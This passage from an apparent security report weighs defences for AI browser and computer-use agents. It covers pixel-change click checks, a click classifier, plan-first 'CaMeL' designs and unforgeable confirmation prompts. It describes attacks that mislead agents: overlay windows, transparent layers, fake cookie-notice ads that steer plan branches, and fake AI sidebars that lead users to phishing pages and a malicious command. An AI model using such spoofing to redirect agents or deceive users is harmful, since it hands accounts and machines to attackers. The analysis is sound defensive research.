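- More than 0.2% of the pixels elsewhere on the screen have changed noticeably.

It also cancels the click if a new window has a title containing a word such as "security" or "alert".

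The attacker in the experiment was a malicious program on the same computer, and such a program can do more than a web page. It either displayed a new window or raised a hidden one over the button the agent was about to click. The check stopped all 180 of these attacks on the Claude agent and added less than a tenth of a second to each action.

Many of those attacks wouldn't have redirected a click anyway. In 180 matching trials without the check, only 75 attacks redirected one. The small banners and ordinary dialogs never redirected the agent's click, although the dialogs often stopped it from finishing the task.

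The check stopped only 1 of 45 attempts at a third attack, in which a transparent layer over a web page redirected the click without changing any pixels. It stopped that one only because an unrelated animation happened to change the screen. The check would also miss a fake login window already present in the first screenshot, because the second screenshot would look the same.

The program didn't cancel any actions in 30 harmless runs, but with so few runs, the true rate of mistaken cancellations could still be around 10%. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, 0.2% of the pixels is an area of about 64 by 64 pixels. A page with a video or an animated advertisement could easily change more than that, so the thresholds would probably need adjusting for ordinary browsing.

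Liu and colleagues check each click directly instead of looking for changes. Their program compares the area around the click with pictures of permitted and forbidden buttons, and the agent's stated reasoning with descriptions of safe and dangerous intentions. On 260 screenshots of professional software, it caught 87.4% of simulated wrong clicks but blocked 11.2% of correct ones. If the mistaken blocks were independent, a task with 20 correct clicks would run without interruption only about 9% of the time. The check also wouldn't catch a convincing fake login window, because its "Sign in" button looks like the real one and the agent's stated intention is harmless.

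### Writing the plan before seeing the screen

Prompt injection works partly because the agent decides what to do next while reading untrusted content. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by separating planning from reading. One model receives the user's request and writes a complete program before seeing any screen. A second model extracts the information the program needs from screenshots, such as where a button is or whether a cookie banner is visible. This information determines which branch the program follows, but it can't add steps.

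The planner has to prepare for many situations it can't see. Its plans averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, and roughly half the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used.

The system completed far fewer tasks with the defence. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the screen, it completed 31 of 109 tasks on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. The 109 appear to be the tasks that Claude had solved without the defence, so the defence reduced completions by 72% with one attempt and 43% with five. These figures may slightly overstate the loss, because an undefended agent might also fail some of the tasks if it tried them again.

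Counting five attempts as a success if any one of them works is also generous. Someone has to recognise which attempt worked, and a failed attempt may already have sent an email or changed a file.

The plan prevents an attacker from adding a new action, but a forged interface can still trigger an action already in the plan. Foerster and colleagues showed this attack, which they call branch steering, with advertisements that imitated cookie notices. Plans often include a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the program clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Checking the page's structure exposed some of the advertisements because their frames were labelled "Advertisement", but others could avoid that label.

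A fake login window could work the same way if the plan included a step for signing in with Google. But the planner could name the expected origin before any page could influence it. The program could then compare that origin with the page's actual origin before typing the password.

### Asking the user through a prompt nobody can forge

Google's agent asks for confirmation before it visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password. It also tries to pause before purchases and messages. The bank check uses a fixed list, so it doesn't depend on the model's judgment, but the list wouldn't include a newly registered copy of a bank's site.

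A confirmation is useful only if the user can trust the information in it. A fooled agent would name the wrong site, so the browser should fill in the real origin itself and anchor the prompt to its own interface, as it does with other permission prompts. The browser must also prevent the agent from clicking the confirmation button. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend a secure interface for actions that only a real user should be able to take.

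The assistant's own panel is a poor place for such a prompt if users can't tell a real panel from a fake one. SquareX's *AI Sidebar Spoofing* showed this in 2025 with a malicious browser extension that imitated the AI sidebar in Comet. When a user asked how to sell cryptocurrency, the fake sidebar linked to a fake Binance login page. In another example, it recommended a file-sharing site that asked for access to the user's Gmail and Google Drive. When a user asked how to install Homebrew, a program for Macs, its instructions were correct except for one command, which gave the attacker control of the computer.

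SquareX found that the attack also worked on Brave, Edge and Firefox. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that early tests showed Atlas was vulnerable too. TechRadar's *OpenAI's shiny new Atlas browser might have some serious security shortcomings* explains that the extension draws the fake sidebar by adding code to web pages, using permissions that many ordinary extensions also request. SquareX's examples are demonstrations, so they don't show how many people would be fooled.

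Even without an extension, a web page could draw a fake sidebar along the edge of its own viewport. As with a fake permission prompt, clicking "Approve" in it wouldn't authorise anything. But the page could use the sidebar to ask for a password, or to tell the user to approve the real prompt that was about to appear.

Too many genuine prompts would also make people less careful. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which repeated requests led people to approve things without thinking. Lee and colleagues' design prompts the user only about tools in its least trusted category. Trail of Bits suggests showing users the exact text the model will receive, but warns that they are unlikely to read long documents and may approve them blindly.
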